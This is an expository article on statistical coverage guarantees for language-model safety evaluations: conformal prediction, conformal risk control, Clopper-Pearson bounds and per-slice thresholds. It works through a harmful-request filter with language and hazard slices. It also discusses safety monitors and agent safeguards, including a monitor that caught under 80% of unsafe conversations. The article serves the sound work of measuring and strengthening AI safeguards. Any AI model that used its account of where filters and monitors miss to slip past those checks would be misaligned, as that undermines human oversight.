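# Coverage guarantees within subsets of scenarios for language-model safety evaluations

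## What a coverage guarantee promises and what an average can hide

A safety evaluation of a language model runs the model, or a filter around it, on a collection of test scenarios and counts the failures. The result is usually a single number, such as the share of harmful requests that got past the filter. Statistical methods can turn this count into a coverage guarantee, which is a statement about untested inputs with a probability that the statement is right. Coverage means the probability that a set of candidate answers contains the true one, or that a reported bound on a failure rate holds, not the share of possible scenarios that were tested. The best-known methods belong to conformal prediction, which *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) traces to work by Vladimir Vovk and collaborators from the late 1990s on. These methods need no assumption about how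 the model works internally.

Most such guarantees are marginal, meaning they hold on average over all scenarios. Evaluators often care about a slice, which is a subset of scenarios defined by a stated rule, such as one hazard category, one language or one type of argument to a software tool. A slice-wise guarantee holds on average within each slice, and a marginal guarantee does not imply it. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a doctor who predicts how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. The predictions can be right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25.

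### Split conformal prediction

Suppose a classifier estimates the probability that a request belongs to each of several categories (fraud, malware, harmless and so on). For each request, the developer wants a set of categories that contains the right one at least 80% of the time, so the target α, the largest error rate allowed, is 0.2.

Split conformal prediction starts with a score that is large when a candidate category fits a request badly. The score can be one minus the probability that the classifier assigns to that category. The developer takes a calibration set of n labelled examples not used in training and computes the score of the correct category for each. The threshold is the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest of these scores, where the brackets mean rounding up. For a new request, the prediction set contains every category whose score is at or below the threshold.

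Suppose the procedure is run on ten examples, with sorted scores of 0.04, 0.07, 0.11, 0.15, 0.22, 0.28, 0.35, 0.47, 0.61 and 0.83. The rank is ⌈11 × 0.8⌉ = ⌈8.8⌉ = 9, and the ninth smallest score is 0.61, so the set includes every category to which the classifier gives a probability of at least 1 − 0.61 = 0.39. A request with probabilities of 0.50 for fraud, 0.41 for malware and 0.09 for harmless gets the set {fraud, malware}. A request with a probability of 0.97 for harmless gets the set {harmless}.

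The method relies on exchangeability, the assumption that reordering the calibration and test examples would not change their joint distribution. If there are no ties, the score of the new request's true category is therefore equally likely to hold any of the eleven ranks when pooled with the other ten scores. The true category is in the prediction set exactly when its score is among the nine smallest, which has probability 9/11, or about 82%. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) proves that, in general, coverage is at least 1−α and, without ties, at most 1−α+1/(n+1).

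The argument holds even if the classifier is bad, but a bad classifier produces high scores on the calibration set, which raise the threshold and make the prediction sets large and unhelpful. The prediction sets are also large when the calibration set is too small for the chosen α. With ten examples and α = 0.05, the rank is ⌈10.45⌉ = 11, but there are only ten scores, so every prediction set contains every category.

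Exchangeability is a weaker assumption than independence (requests drawn without replacement from one fixed pool are exchangeable but not independent), but it is easy to break. It fails if the calibration requests come from a red team, people whose job is to provoke harmful behaviour, and the test requests come from the public. A developer can also lose the guarantee by trying two classifiers on the calibration set and keeping the one with the smaller error there. The developer has then used the calibration requests to choose the score function, so their scores are no longer exchangeable with the score of a new request.

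### From prediction sets to a filter

A harmful-request filter blocks a request if a classifier rates its harmfulness, on a scale from 0 to 1, at or above a threshold t. The filter does not return a set of answers, and the failure of interest is a harmful request that gets through.

Conformal risk control extends the conformal recipe to failures of this kind. It works with a loss, a number with a known maximum B that measures how badly the system did on one example, and it chooses a threshold that keeps the expected loss on a new example at or below α. For the filter, the loss on a harmful request is 1 if the filter misses it and 0 if the filter blocks it, so B = 1 and the expected loss is the miss rate. With R̂(t) for the average loss on n harmful calibration requests, the developer picks the least strict threshold that satisfies

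n/(n+1) · R̂(t) + B/(n+1) ≤ α.

For the filter, this reduces to (misses + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α. With 200 harmful requests and a target of 5%, misses + 1 can be at most 10.05, so the filter can miss at most nine requests, and the developer sets t at the tenth-lowest rating. Split conformal prediction gives the same threshold if the score is the negative of the rating, since ⌈201 × 0.95⌉ = 191 and the 191st smallest negative rating corresponds to the tenth-lowest rating. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the two procedures coincide whenever the loss is either a hit or a miss.

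The proof starts with the case where the developer also knows the loss on the new request, and picks the least strict threshold at which the average of all n+1 losses is at most α. By exchangeability, the new request is equally likely to be any of the n+1, so its expected loss at that threshold is at most α. In practice the developer can't compute this threshold, but the formula above uses the largest possible value, B, in place of the unseen loss, so its threshold is at least as strict. A stricter filter never has a larger loss, so the expected loss is still at most α.

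The method can fail at that last step. As the filter gets stricter, the number of missed harmful requests cannot rise, but the share of blocked requests that were harmless may go up or down. For losses that can move both ways, the recipe can produce an expected loss arbitrarily close to B. Replacing the loss at each threshold with the worst loss at that threshold or any stricter one restores the guarantee, but this is wasteful unless the loss was nearly monotone to begin with. The basic recipe is also not the most efficient one possible. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) gives a construction that improves any valid rule for bounding an expected loss and, like the basic recipe, assumes only exchangeability.

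Which examples the loss is averaged over matters as much as the loss itself. In the filter example above, misses are averaged over harmful requests. *CORA* (2026), a safeguard for agents that operate mobile apps, bounds the probability, over all proposed actions, that an action is harmful and the agent carries it out. The paper describes a 1% target as a limit on the share of autonomous actions that are harmful, but the formula guarantees less. If the agent carries out only half of the proposed actions, 2% of those it carries out could be harmful. If only 2% of proposed actions are harmful, a safeguard that lets half of the harmful ones through still meets the 1% target.

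### On average over calibration sets, or for the one in hand

The 5% in the filter example is an average over future requests and over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn, although the developer has drawn only one.

If the draws are independent and have no ties, and the threshold is the k-th smallest of n scores, the true coverage follows a Beta(k, n+1−k) distribution, as the textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues derives. This is also the distribution of the k-th smallest of n uniform random numbers. In the example with ten scores, the distribution is Beta(9, 2). Its mean is 82%, but about 38% of calibration sets would leave the true coverage below the 80% target, and about one in twenty would leave it below 60%. The filter with 200 harmful requests varies less. Its true miss rate averages just under 5% with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, but it still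 exceeds 5% for about 45% of calibration sets. The spread shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes roughly four times as many examples.

Experiments show the same thing. In the risk-control paper, Angelopoulos and colleagues calibrated a system that marks polyps in images of the gut, aiming to miss at most 10% of polyp pixels on average. Over 1,000 random splits, each with 1,000 calibration images, the mean share missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points. The mean stayed below the target, as guaranteed, but a spread of that size implies that many single splits exceeded 10%. Some of the spread comes from the 781 images used for checking rather than from the calibration.

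A high-probability guarantee addresses this by having the developer choose a failure probability δ, say 0.05, and requiring the true miss rate to be at most α for all but a fraction δ of calibration sets. The filter may then miss at most four of the 200 calibration requests, compared with nine under the expectation guarantee. If the developer sets the threshold so that the filter misses exactly m of the 200, the probability that the true miss rate exceeds 5% equals the probability of getting at most m failures in 200 independent trials that each fail with probability 5%. That probability is 2.6% for m = 4, which is below δ, and 6.2% for m = 5, which is above it.

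The calculation also works in reverse, turning an observed count into the Clopper-Pearson bound, which the statisticians C. J. Clopper and E. S. Pearson published in 1934. An evaluator tests a fixed system on n independent examples and sees k failures. The upper bound U is the failure rate at which the probability of k or fewer failures is δ. If the true rate were higher than U, the probability of seeing so few failures would be below δ, so an evaluator who reports "at most U" is wrong at most a fraction δ of the time. With no failures, U = 1 − δ^(1/n), which is 3.0% for 100 tests and δ = 0.05. Two failures in 100 give an observed rate of 2% and a bound of 6.2%. Because the bound uses the binomial distribution rather than a normal approximation, it stays valid for small n and for rates near zero, where most safety failure rates lie. It applies only to pass-or-fail outcomes; graded losses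 need other inequalities.

High-probability guarantees also need stronger assumptions. Exchangeability is enough for a guarantee that holds in expectation. A guarantee that the calibration set in hand is probably a decent one requires its scores to concentrate around their true distribution, and the textbook's concentration results assume independent draws from a single distribution.

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of calibration. Its monitor follows a safety signal while a language model produces its output, and raises an alarm the first time the signal drops below a threshold. The loss was a false alarm on a safe output, so the guarantees covered only false alarms. Both calibrations met their guarantees on mathematical reasoning and on harmful conversations. On the mathematics, the threshold calibrated in expectation caught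 more of the wrong answers, as expected of the less cautious setting. On red-teaming conversations, with Meta's Llama Guard classifier as the signal, the monitors kept false alarms under control but caught fewer than 80% of the unsafe conversations.

### A calibrated rule and a reported bound

A slice-wise guarantee can apply to a rule or to a reported bound. A developer calibrates a rule, such as the filter's threshold, so that the miss rate in each slice meets a target. An evaluator reports a bound for a system whose settings are already fixed, such as "in the malware category, this filter misses at most 6.2% of harmful requests".

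A guarantee on a rule controls what the system does, but it doesn't limit how much usefulness the system loses. For example, a filter that blocks every request has a miss rate of zero in every slice. A guarantee on a bound doesn't change the system and covers only whether the report is correct. Even a bound of 40% can be correct, so "valid at 95% confidence" doesn't mean that the system is safe.

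Evaluators need fresh examples to check a rule independently, and to check it within each slice they need fresh examples from that slice. A bound computed on the calibration examples isn't an independent check. The recipe above places exactly nine misses among the 200 calibration requests whichever classifier it uses, so evaluators learn nothing about this particular filter from that count. If the developer also tried several classifiers on those requests and kept the most convenient one, a bound computed from the same data can be too low.

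### How a slice disappears into an average

Let r be the failure rate over all scenarios and p the slice mass, the share of all scenarios that fall in the slice. The overall rate is a weighted average:

r = p · (rate in the slice) + (1 − p) · (rate elsewhere).

If the overall failure rate is r and a slice makes up a fraction p of the scenarios, the failure rate in the slice is at most r/p, and it reaches r/p when every failure falls inside the slice. An overall rate of 2% therefore allows a rate of up to 4% in a slice that makes up 50% of the scenarios, 10% in a slice of 20%, 40% in a slice of 5%, and 100% in a slice of 2% or less.

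The extreme case needs an improbable concentration of failures, but ordinary causes can produce one nearly as severe. Suppose a filter faces 1,000 harmful requests, 950 in English and 50 in Welsh, and its classifier tends to underrate the harm in Welsh requests because it was trained on little Welsh. With one threshold for both languages, the filter might miss four English requests and 16 Welsh ones. The overall miss rate would be 2%, but the rate would be 0.4% in English and 32% in Welsh. The gap arises because the same threshold is applied to ratings that are distributed differently in the two languages. If the distributions were the same, a threshold that met the target miss rate overall would also meet it in each language.

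Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, found this kind of unevenness in a language model's answers. They had GPT-3.5-Turbo, now an old model, write short biographies of people with Wikipedia pages, then applied a conformal filter that deletes doubtful claims so that few false ones remain. The filter used the same threshold for everyone. When they grouped the biographies by how many views each person's page received in a month, the error rate varied between groups, and the filtered answers were substantially less reliable for people who probably appeared little in the model's training data. Biographies of people with fewer than 100 views made up 1.5% of the data. By the arithmetic above, the filter could fail on every one of them and still meet an overall error target of 1.5% or more.

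A developer can limit the error rate in every sufficiently large slice by setting a stricter overall target. Barber and colleagues point out that if the marginal error rate is at most α·p, the error rate is at most α in every slice of mass p or more, even slices nobody has identified. To keep misses at or below 5% in every slice that makes up at least 5% of harmful requests, a developer would calibrate the filter to an overall target of 0.25%. That takes at least 399 harmful calibration requests. With exactly 399, the filter may miss none of them, so its threshold must be the lowest rating that any of them received. A great many harmless requests will be rated above a threshold that low. Barber and colleagues reject this method as unsatisfactory, but they also prove that a guarantee for all subsets of a given mass cannot do essentially better.

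### One slice at a time, or all of them at once

If the slices are named and each has its own labelled examples, an evaluator can compute a separate bound for each slice, which is wrong with probability at most δ. If a report has 20 slices, the tests are independent, and each bound fails with probability 5%, then the probability that at least one bound is wrong is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. This is not a problem for a reader who only wants to know about the malware slice, but a reader who looks for the worst slice, or who takes the report as evidence that no slice is bad, needs all the bounds to hold at once.

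The Bonferroni correction limits the chance that at least one slice's bound is false to δ by dividing δ by the number of slices. With 20 slices and an overall δ of 0.05, the evaluator computes each bound at δ = 0.0025. The probability that at least one of several events occurs is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so the chance that at least one bound is false is at most 20 × 0.0025 = 0.05. This holds even if the slices are dependent or overlap, so the same Welsh request about malware can count in both a language slice and a hazard slice.

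The correction loosens the bound less than it might seem. After no failures in n tests, the bound is roughly ln(1/δ)/n, so dividing δ among the slices makes it grow only with the logarithm of their number. The last column below applies the same division of δ to the filter's threshold, with 200 harmful calibration requests in each slice and a 5% target.

| Slices | δ for each slice | Clopper-Pearson bound after 0 misses in 100 tests | Misses allowed among 200 calibration requests |
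| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.05 | 3.0% | 4 |
| 20 | 0.0025 | 5.8% | 2 |
| 200 | 0.00025 | 8.0% | 0 |

Expectation guarantees have no δ to divide, so they extend to many slices without correction, but they don't ensure that every slice meets its target once the thresholds are set. Aldirawi and Guo (2026), in *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control*, calibrate one threshold per slice and prove that the expected loss in each slice is at most that slice's target. This expectation averages over calibration sets, and they state explicitly that it is not a high-probability guarantee for the calibration set actually observed. Suppose a developer applies this method to 20 slices, each with 200 harmful requests and a 5% target. Each threshold has a 45% chance, as calculated earlier, of a true miss rate above 5%, so the developer should expect about nine of the 20 slices to be over target when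 the filter goes live, even though all 20 guarantees hold.

The Bonferroni correction also requires a finite list of slices, fixed before the evaluator looks at the results. It cannot be used to guarantee coverage in every conceivable subset of scenarios, because there is no finite number of subsets to divide by.

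## Proofs that no method can cover every subset

The smallest possible slice contains a single input. If a prediction set had at least a 1−α chance of containing the right answer at every input, it would meet the target in every slice, because a slice's error rate is an average over its inputs. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) and *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (Lei and Wasserman, 2012) proved that no useful method can guarantee such coverage at every input without assumptions about the data.

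### Coverage at every single input

Both papers consider distribution-free methods, whose guarantee holds whatever distribution the examples come from. Suppose one of these methods predicts a number, such as the fall in a patient's blood pressure, and the inputs vary continuously, so that no exact input recurs. Vovk showed that if the method guarantees coverage at every input, then at almost every input its prediction set has infinite length with probability at least 1−α, so the expected length is infinite. If the method instead predicts one of a finite list of categories, the set contains each category with probability at least 1−α. With five categories and α = 0.05, the set contains at least 4.75 of them on average.

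Angelopoulos and colleagues give a short proof that takes any input x and any answer y, however absurd, and alters the data distribution slightly. Under the altered distribution, an example is exactly (x, y) with a tiny probability ε and otherwise comes from the real distribution. There, y is always the right answer at x, so the method must include y in its set for x with probability at least 1−α. But n calibration examples contain the planted pair with probability at most nε. With 1,000 examples and an ε of one in a million, that is at most 0.1%, so under the real distribution the method must still include y with probability at least 1−α−0.001. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, this probability is at least 1−α.

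The result applies to every continuous distribution of inputs. A method with this guarantee can't return short intervals on well-behaved data and long ones only on erratic data, because it can't tell from the calibration examples which kind of data it faces at x. It can do no better than to ignore the data, returning every possible answer with probability 1−α and an empty set otherwise. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) derives the same kind of limit from a result on hypothesis tests that goes back to the statistician Lucien Le Cam.

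Prompts to a language model are discrete, and some recur. Vovk points out that a method can achieve coverage at a recurring input by ignoring all examples with other inputs. That works for a common greeting, but most prompts are too rare. For a prompt that makes up a share q of the traffic, a similar argument applies, using an altered world where only the right answer to that prompt is different. A method that guarantees coverage at that prompt must include any given answer with probability at least 1−α−nq. If the prompt makes up one in ten million, with 1,000 calibration examples and α = 0.05, this lower bound is 94.99%.

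A harmful-request filter that guaranteed a miss rate of at most 5% on every single harmful request would have to block nearly everything. It would have to block each rare request, harmful or not, with a probability of about 95%. The classifier may correctly rate a question about cooking pasta as harmless, but a distribution-free guarantee has to hold even if the classifier is wrong about that question.

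### Coverage on every subset above a given size

Barber and colleagues studied a weaker requirement, coverage of at least 1−α on every subset of inputs with probability at least p. Coverage may fall below 1−α on smaller subsets.

An overall error rate of at most αp guarantees an error rate of at most α in every subset that makes up at least a fraction p of the population, because even if every error falls inside one such subset, its error rate is at most αp/p = α. To get 95% coverage on every tenth of the population (α = 0.05 and p = 0.1), a developer needs 99.5% coverage overall.

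For a filter with a fixed threshold, a looser overall target is not enough, because the harmful requests that the filter misses are themselves a subset. Suppose they make up 2% of harmful requests and p is 10%. Adding any other 8% of harmful requests gives a subset of mass 10% in which the filter misses one request in five. In general, if the filter misses a share m of harmful requests, and m is below p, its miss rate is m/p in some subset of mass p. It therefore meets the target in all such subsets only if m is at most αp. With a short list of named slices, all the misses would fall in the same slice only by bad luck, but when every subset is allowed, some subset always contains them all.

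Prediction sets need a longer argument, because the right answer can vary between examples with the same input. Suppose the answer equals some function f(x) plus a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The interval f(x) ± 1.96 covers 95% of answers at every input, so it also covers 95% on every subset of inputs without being widened. But this works only because the errors are normal with that spread, which a distribution-free method can't assume.

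Barber and colleagues prove that if a method's guarantee holds for every distribution and every subset of inputs of mass p, the method must also cover at least 1−α of every set of input-answer pairs of mass p, including sets made up entirely of unusual answers. The interval f(x) ± 1.96 fails this condition at p = 0.05 because 5% of pairs fall outside it, and it covers none of them.

The proof replaces the real distribution with a long list of M pairs drawn from it. If inputs vary continuously, no two pairs on the list share an input, so any set of pairs from the list corresponds to a set of inputs, and the method's guarantee applies to it. The n calibration examples and the test example look the same whether they are drawn from the list or from the real distribution, unless the same pair is drawn twice. The chance of a repeat is at most n(n+1)/(2M), which shrinks to zero as the list grows.

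The argument about missed requests now carries over to missed pairs. If the method's prediction sets hardly depend on which calibration examples it received, its overall error rate can't be much above αp. The full theorem also allows for sets that vary. Write L(1−t) for the shortest average length of any prediction set with overall coverage 1−t, built with full knowledge of the distribution. Barber and colleagues show that the expected length of the method's sets is at least the smallest value, over all c between 0 and 1, of

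(1−α)/(1−cα) · L(1−cαp).

At c = 1 this is L(1−αp), the length of the best possible set at the stricter overall target. Smaller values of c describe methods that return an empty set with some probability, and otherwise a set calibrated to the even stricter error rate cαp.

How much longer the intervals must be depends on how common extreme answers are. The table below takes α = 0.05 and gives the lower bound as a multiple of the length of an ordinary 95% interval. One column assumes normal errors, and the other assumes errors from Student's t distribution with two degrees of freedom, which produces extreme values far more often. Gambling doesn't lower the bound in any of these cases, so every entry uses c = 1.

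| Smallest subset covered (p) | Overall coverage needed | Fewest calibration examples for a finite interval | Length, normal errors | Length, heavy-tailed errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole population | 95% | 19 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 99.5% | 199 | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| 1% | 99.95% | 1,999 | 1.8 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 99.995% | 19,999 | 2.1 | 33 |

So, unlike the result for single inputs, the theorem doesn't force intervals to be infinite. With normally distributed errors and plenty of data, a developer might accept the wider intervals.

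An evaluator who reports a bound on a fixed system can use the same arithmetic. If U is a Clopper-Pearson bound on the overall failure rate, U/p bounds the failure rate in every subset of mass p or more. These bounds need no Bonferroni correction, because they are all correct whenever U is. With no failures in 1,000 independent tests and δ = 0.05, U is 0.30%, so the failure rate is at most 6.0% in every subset that makes up at least 5% of scenarios. With ten failures, the bound for such subsets rises to about 34%. Much of that 34% comes from how concentrated failures can be, rather than from sampling error. If a system always gives the same result on a given scenario and fails on 1% of scenarios, some subset of mass 5% contains all the failures and has a failure rate of 20%.

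### Restricting the class of subsets

Most subsets are arbitrary collections of unrelated requests that no evaluator cares about. Barber and colleagues therefore also consider guarantees for a restricted class of subsets, such as all balls, where a ball contains every input within some distance of a given point. Their method computes a separate threshold for each of these subsets that contains enough calibration examples, then gives a new input the most cautious threshold among the subsets that contain it. The coverage guarantee holds for any class, but in a very rich class almost every input belongs to some subset with an extremely cautious threshold, so the prediction sets become as large as before. The method can also be impractical to compute because it takes a maximum over subsets that may be infinite in number.

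A standard measure of a class's richness is its Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number m such that the class can pick out every subset of some set of m points. Intervals on a line have VC dimension 2. Given two points, some interval contains both, some interval contains neither, and each point has an interval that contains it alone. Given three points, no interval contains the outer two without the middle one. Balls in d-dimensional space have VC dimension d+1. A finite list of slices has a small VC dimension because picking out every subset of m points takes 2^m different sets. A list of 20 slices therefore has VC dimension at most 4.

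With n labelled examples, restricting the class of subsets gains nothing if its VC dimension is 2n+2 or more, because the lower bound is the same as for all subsets. This result uses a slightly stricter version of the dimension and assumes that the guarantee holds for all exchangeable data. For guarantees that cover only independent data, Barber and colleagues proved it only for dimensions far above n². If the VC dimension is far below pn/log²(n), their method's intervals are nearly as short as they would be if the true error distribution within each set were known.

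Suppose a developer represents each prompt by 768 numbers and wants coverage on every ball that contains at least 10% of prompts. The VC dimension of these balls is 769. With 383 labelled examples or fewer, a guarantee for all balls is as hard to achieve as a guarantee for all subsets. The favourable result requires pn/log²(n) to be much larger than 769, and that quantity only reaches 769 at about 1.6 million examples. The theorem also contains an unspecified constant, so it can't be used to calculate how many examples are enough. Neither result shows whether covering all balls is easier than covering all subsets when the developer has between a few hundred and a few million examples.

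Lee and Ren (2025) put these requirements into a common form in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*. Each input gets a non-negative weight, and the weighted average error rate must be at most α. A weight of 1 inside a slice and 0 outside gives the slice's error rate, while weights concentrated on one input give the error rate at that input. How hard the requirement is to meet depends on which weightings must meet it at once.

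Lee and Ren require a low error rate only under most weightings, rather than all. For example, they bound the root mean square of the error rates in neighbourhoods around different inputs. Their method guarantees this bound exactly with a finite sample and no assumptions about the distribution. If the root mean square is at most 5%, at most one neighbourhood in 16 can have an error rate of 20% or more, whereas an average of 5% would allow one in four. The developer still doesn't learn which neighbourhoods have high error rates, which matters if, for example, they all involve one language.

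### A floor on abstention

A system that may abstain can meet an error target by answering only when it is likely to be right. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, calculates how much it must abstain. Let μ be the base error of a slice, meaning the error rate if the system answered everything in it, and let a be the share of the slice on which it abstains. The system answers the remaining 1−a and gets at most a fraction α of those wrong, which contributes at most α(1−a) to μ. The inputs on which it abstains contribute at most a, which happens if it would have got every one of them wrong. So

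μ ≤ α(1−a) + a, which rearranges to a ≥ (μ−α)/(1−α).

If the average base error μ is at or below the target α, the floor on abstention is zero. Kotte measured base errors for five open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The average error was 3.3% on extracting data into a fixed format, so with a 10% target the models could answer everything. On NQ Open, a set of factual questions, the average was 80.4%, so the floor is (0.804−0.10)/0.90 = 78.2%. At that error rate, a model would get 196 of 1,000 questions right. Even if it answered all 196, it could give at most 21 wrong answers while keeping its error rate within 10%, so it would have to abstain on the other 783.

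Suppose 95% of a system's inputs resemble the extraction task and 5% resemble NQ Open. Its overall error is about 7.2%, so it meets a 10% target without abstaining. But to meet the target in both slices, it has to abstain on more than three quarters of the factual questions.

Unlike the results on prediction sets, this limit does not come from ignorance of the distribution, so more calibration data can't lower it, but a better model can. On a task of finding names in news text, the floor was 35.6% for a model with 3 billion parameters and 15.6% for one with 72 billion. Kotte describes the algebra as elementary and close to the older theory of classifiers with a reject option, and recommends the formula as a check before any calibration. But an evaluator has to estimate μ. With 400 test questions and a 10% target, the floor that the evaluator can assert with 95% confidence is 6.8 percentage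 points below the one computed from the observed error.

Actual abstention is usually higher than the floor. To reach the floor on right-or-wrong questions, a system must abstain only on questions it would get wrong. If its confidence score carries no information about correctness, its answers have the same error rate μ as the whole slice, and it can meet a target below μ only by abstaining on everything. The floor is also higher when the maximum loss M is below 1, because each abstention then removes less loss, and the formula becomes (μ−α)/(M−α). For μ = 0.2 and α = 0.1, the floor is 11% if M = 1 and 25% if M = 0.5.

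### Listed slices and added assumptions

A developer can still guarantee coverage within each slice on a limited list fixed in advance, because a slice with positive probability keeps yielding examples to calibrate on. Lei and Wasserman divide the inputs into small cells and guarantee coverage within each one. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) describes guarantees of this kind as a partial way around the impossibility result, and includes guarantees for each correct answer as well as for groups of inputs. A guarantee on the filter's miss rate is conditional on the correct answer, since the miss rate averages over harmful requests alone.

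The other way to avoid these impossibility results is to assume something about the distribution. Vovk notes that useful prediction sets with coverage at every input exist if the data follow a linear model with normal errors. If the real data don't follow that model, the guarantee no longer holds.

A milder assumption is that the distribution of answers changes smoothly from one input to the next, so nearby examples are informative. Lei and Wasserman prove that, under conditions like this, their method's coverage at every input approaches the target as the sample grows and the cells shrink. If the assumption fails, the guarantee within each cell still holds. But an evaluator can't use the convergence result to determine how far coverage is from the target with the examples available. Smoothness is also doubtful for prompts, because changing one word can turn a question about killing a computer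 process into one about killing a person.

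## Methods with proofs for slices named in advance

A developer who knows which slices matter can list them before calibration and keep the error rate in each at or below a target. The methods below set a rule, such as the threshold of a harmful-request filter, rather than bound the failure rate of a fixed system. They differ mainly in how they treat a request that belongs to several slices.

### One threshold per slice

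If every request belongs to exactly one slice, the developer can split the calibration set by slice and run the ordinary procedure on each. Vovk and colleagues introduced this method in 2003 as Mondrian conformal prediction, named after the painter Piet Mondrian, who divided his canvases into rectangles.

Suppose a filter has a target miss rate of 5% in both English and Welsh, and the calibration set contains 200 harmful English requests and 50 harmful Welsh ones. The filter may miss up to nine of the English requests, as calculated earlier. In Welsh, (misses + 1)/51 must be at most 0.05, so the filter may miss at most one. The developer therefore sets the Welsh threshold at the second-lowest Welsh rating.

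The proof adds only one step to the proof for a single threshold, which is to condition on the slice memberships of the calibration examples and the new example. Swapping two Welsh requests doesn't change these memberships, so if all the examples are exchangeable, the Welsh ones are still exchangeable among themselves given the memberships. A new Welsh request is therefore equally likely to hold any rank among the 51 Welsh ratings, and the filter misses it with probability 2/51, or 3.9%. The rate is below 5% because ranks are whole numbers. Without ties, the shortfall is always less than 1/(n+1), where n is the number of calibration examples in the slice.

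More calibration data would not make a single overall threshold work equally well in both languages. *A unified theory of conditional coverage in conformal prediction with applications* (Min, Peng and Zou, 2026) divides the gap between a method's coverage within a slice and its target into three parts: error in estimating the score, chance error from a finite calibration set, and a mismatch between the calibrated threshold and the correct threshold for the slice. More calibration examples reduce the chance error but not the mismatch. Using a separate threshold for each language removes the mismatch.

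Aldirawi and Guo extend the method to graded losses. For each slice k, the developer picks the least strict threshold t that satisfies

n_k/(n_k+1) · R̂_k(t) + B_k/(n_k+1) ≤ α_k,

which is the conformal risk control formula with the slice's own count n_k, average calibration loss R̂_k(t), maximum loss B_k and target α_k. A developer can therefore demand a 1% miss rate for weapons and accept 5% for spam. The value of B_k has to be a true maximum, fixed in advance. The largest loss in the calibration set isn't enough, because the proof substitutes B_k for the unseen loss on the new example.

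In one of their simulations, a model assigned grades from 0 to 4 to examples from three equally common groups, and its predictions were much noisier in one group. The loss was the distance from the true grade to the nearest grade in the prediction set, and the target loss was 0.5. A single threshold gave an average loss of 0.497 overall but 1.091 in the noisiest group. Separate thresholds for each group brought the loss close to 0.5 in every group, and the prediction sets contained 2.22 grades on average. Calibrating each group for a high-probability guarantee instead, with a 10% failure probability per group, raised the average to 2.39 grades.

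Luo and Zhou (2025), in *Conditional Conformal Risk Adaptation*, had already used separate risk-control thresholds for images of the gut. They divided the images into strata by their characteristics and gave each stratum its own threshold for marking polyps. Together with a new score, the separate thresholds made the share of polyp pixels missed more consistent from image to image.

### Splitting overlapping slices into cells

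Slices in a safety evaluation usually overlap. A Welsh-language request for malware belongs to both a language slice and a hazard slice, so sorting by slice no longer assigns each request to a single group.

A developer can divide overlapping slices into disjoint cells, one for each combination of slices, and calibrate each cell separately. If every cell meets the target, so does every slice, because a slice's error rate is a weighted average of its cells' error rates. This guarantee is stronger than the developer asked for, since it also holds within each combination.

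The obstacle is the number of cells, which can reach 2^m for m overlapping slices because a request can be in or out of each one. Twenty languages and 12 hazard categories make 32 slices, but 240 cells if every request has one language and one hazard. At a 5% target, a cell needs at least 19 calibration examples to support a useful threshold. The developer therefore needs at least 4,560 harmful requests, even if they are spread evenly across cells, compared with 380 to reach the same minimum in every language and every hazard. If one request can involve several hazards, each language has up to 4,095 combinations of hazards, and most of those cells will be empty.

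### An example with two overlapping slices

Suppose a developer wants the filter to miss at most 10% of harmful Welsh requests and at most 10% of harmful malware requests across all languages. Software identifies the language and topic of each request from its text. The harmful requests in these two slices fall into three equally large cells: Welsh malware requests, English malware requests and Welsh requests about other topics.

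The classifier recognises malware requests equally well in both languages but tends to score other harmful Welsh requests too low. For any threshold t up to 0.6, the filter misses a fraction 0.2t of malware requests in each language and 0.6t of the other harmful Welsh requests. We ignore sampling error by assuming that the developer knows these fractions exactly.

With a single threshold t for all Welsh requests, the miss rate in the Welsh slice is the average of 0.2t and 0.6t, or 0.4t, which reaches 10% at t = 0.25. In the malware slice, the miss rate is 0.2t, which reaches 10% at t = 0.5. The developer still has to choose a threshold for Welsh malware requests, which belong to both slices.

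### Calibrating each slice and taking the union

The simplest solution, from Barber and colleagues, is to give a request that falls in several slices the strictest of those slices' thresholds, so a Welsh malware request gets 0.25. Aldirawi and Guo extend this rule to graded losses. They call it a union because the final prediction set contains every answer in at least one slice's set.

The guarantee still holds because every harmful Welsh request is now subject to the Welsh threshold or a stricter one. A stricter threshold can't increase the number of misses, so the Welsh miss rate stays within the bound guaranteed by calibration on the Welsh slice. The same argument applies to malware and to any number of slices. Each slice's threshold is calibrated on all the calibration examples in that slice, including those it shares with other slices.

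The drawback is excess caution. The Welsh slice misses exactly 10%, but the malware slice misses 10% of its English half and only 5% of its Welsh half, or 7.5% overall. The developer could let more malware-related requests through, including harmless questions about computer security, and still meet the target. The excess tends to grow with the number of slices, since each additional slice can make a request's threshold stricter but never looser. Sampling error adds to the excess, because even if ten slices all needed the same threshold, the strictest of ten noisy estimates would usually be too strict.

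### Fitting all the thresholds together

*Batch Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (Jung, Noarov and colleagues, 2022) avoids this excess by fitting the thresholds of all slices jointly. Its first algorithm, BatchGCP, starts from an initial threshold and adds an adjustment for each slice that contains the request, so a request in two slices receives both adjustments.

The algorithm chooses the adjustments that minimise the pinball loss. With a 10% target, each harmful calibration request adds the distance between its rating and its threshold, multiplied by 0.9 if the rating is below the threshold and the filter misses the request, or by 0.1 if the filter blocks it. The total is a convex function of the adjustments, so standard software finds the minimum quickly.

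Raising the threshold of every Welsh request by a tiny amount increases the loss by 0.9 times that amount for each missed Welsh request and decreases it by 0.1 times that amount for each blocked one. At the minimum these two effects cancel, so there are nine blocked requests for each missed one, which is the intended miss rate of 10%. The same balance holds for each adjustment, whether or not the slices overlap.

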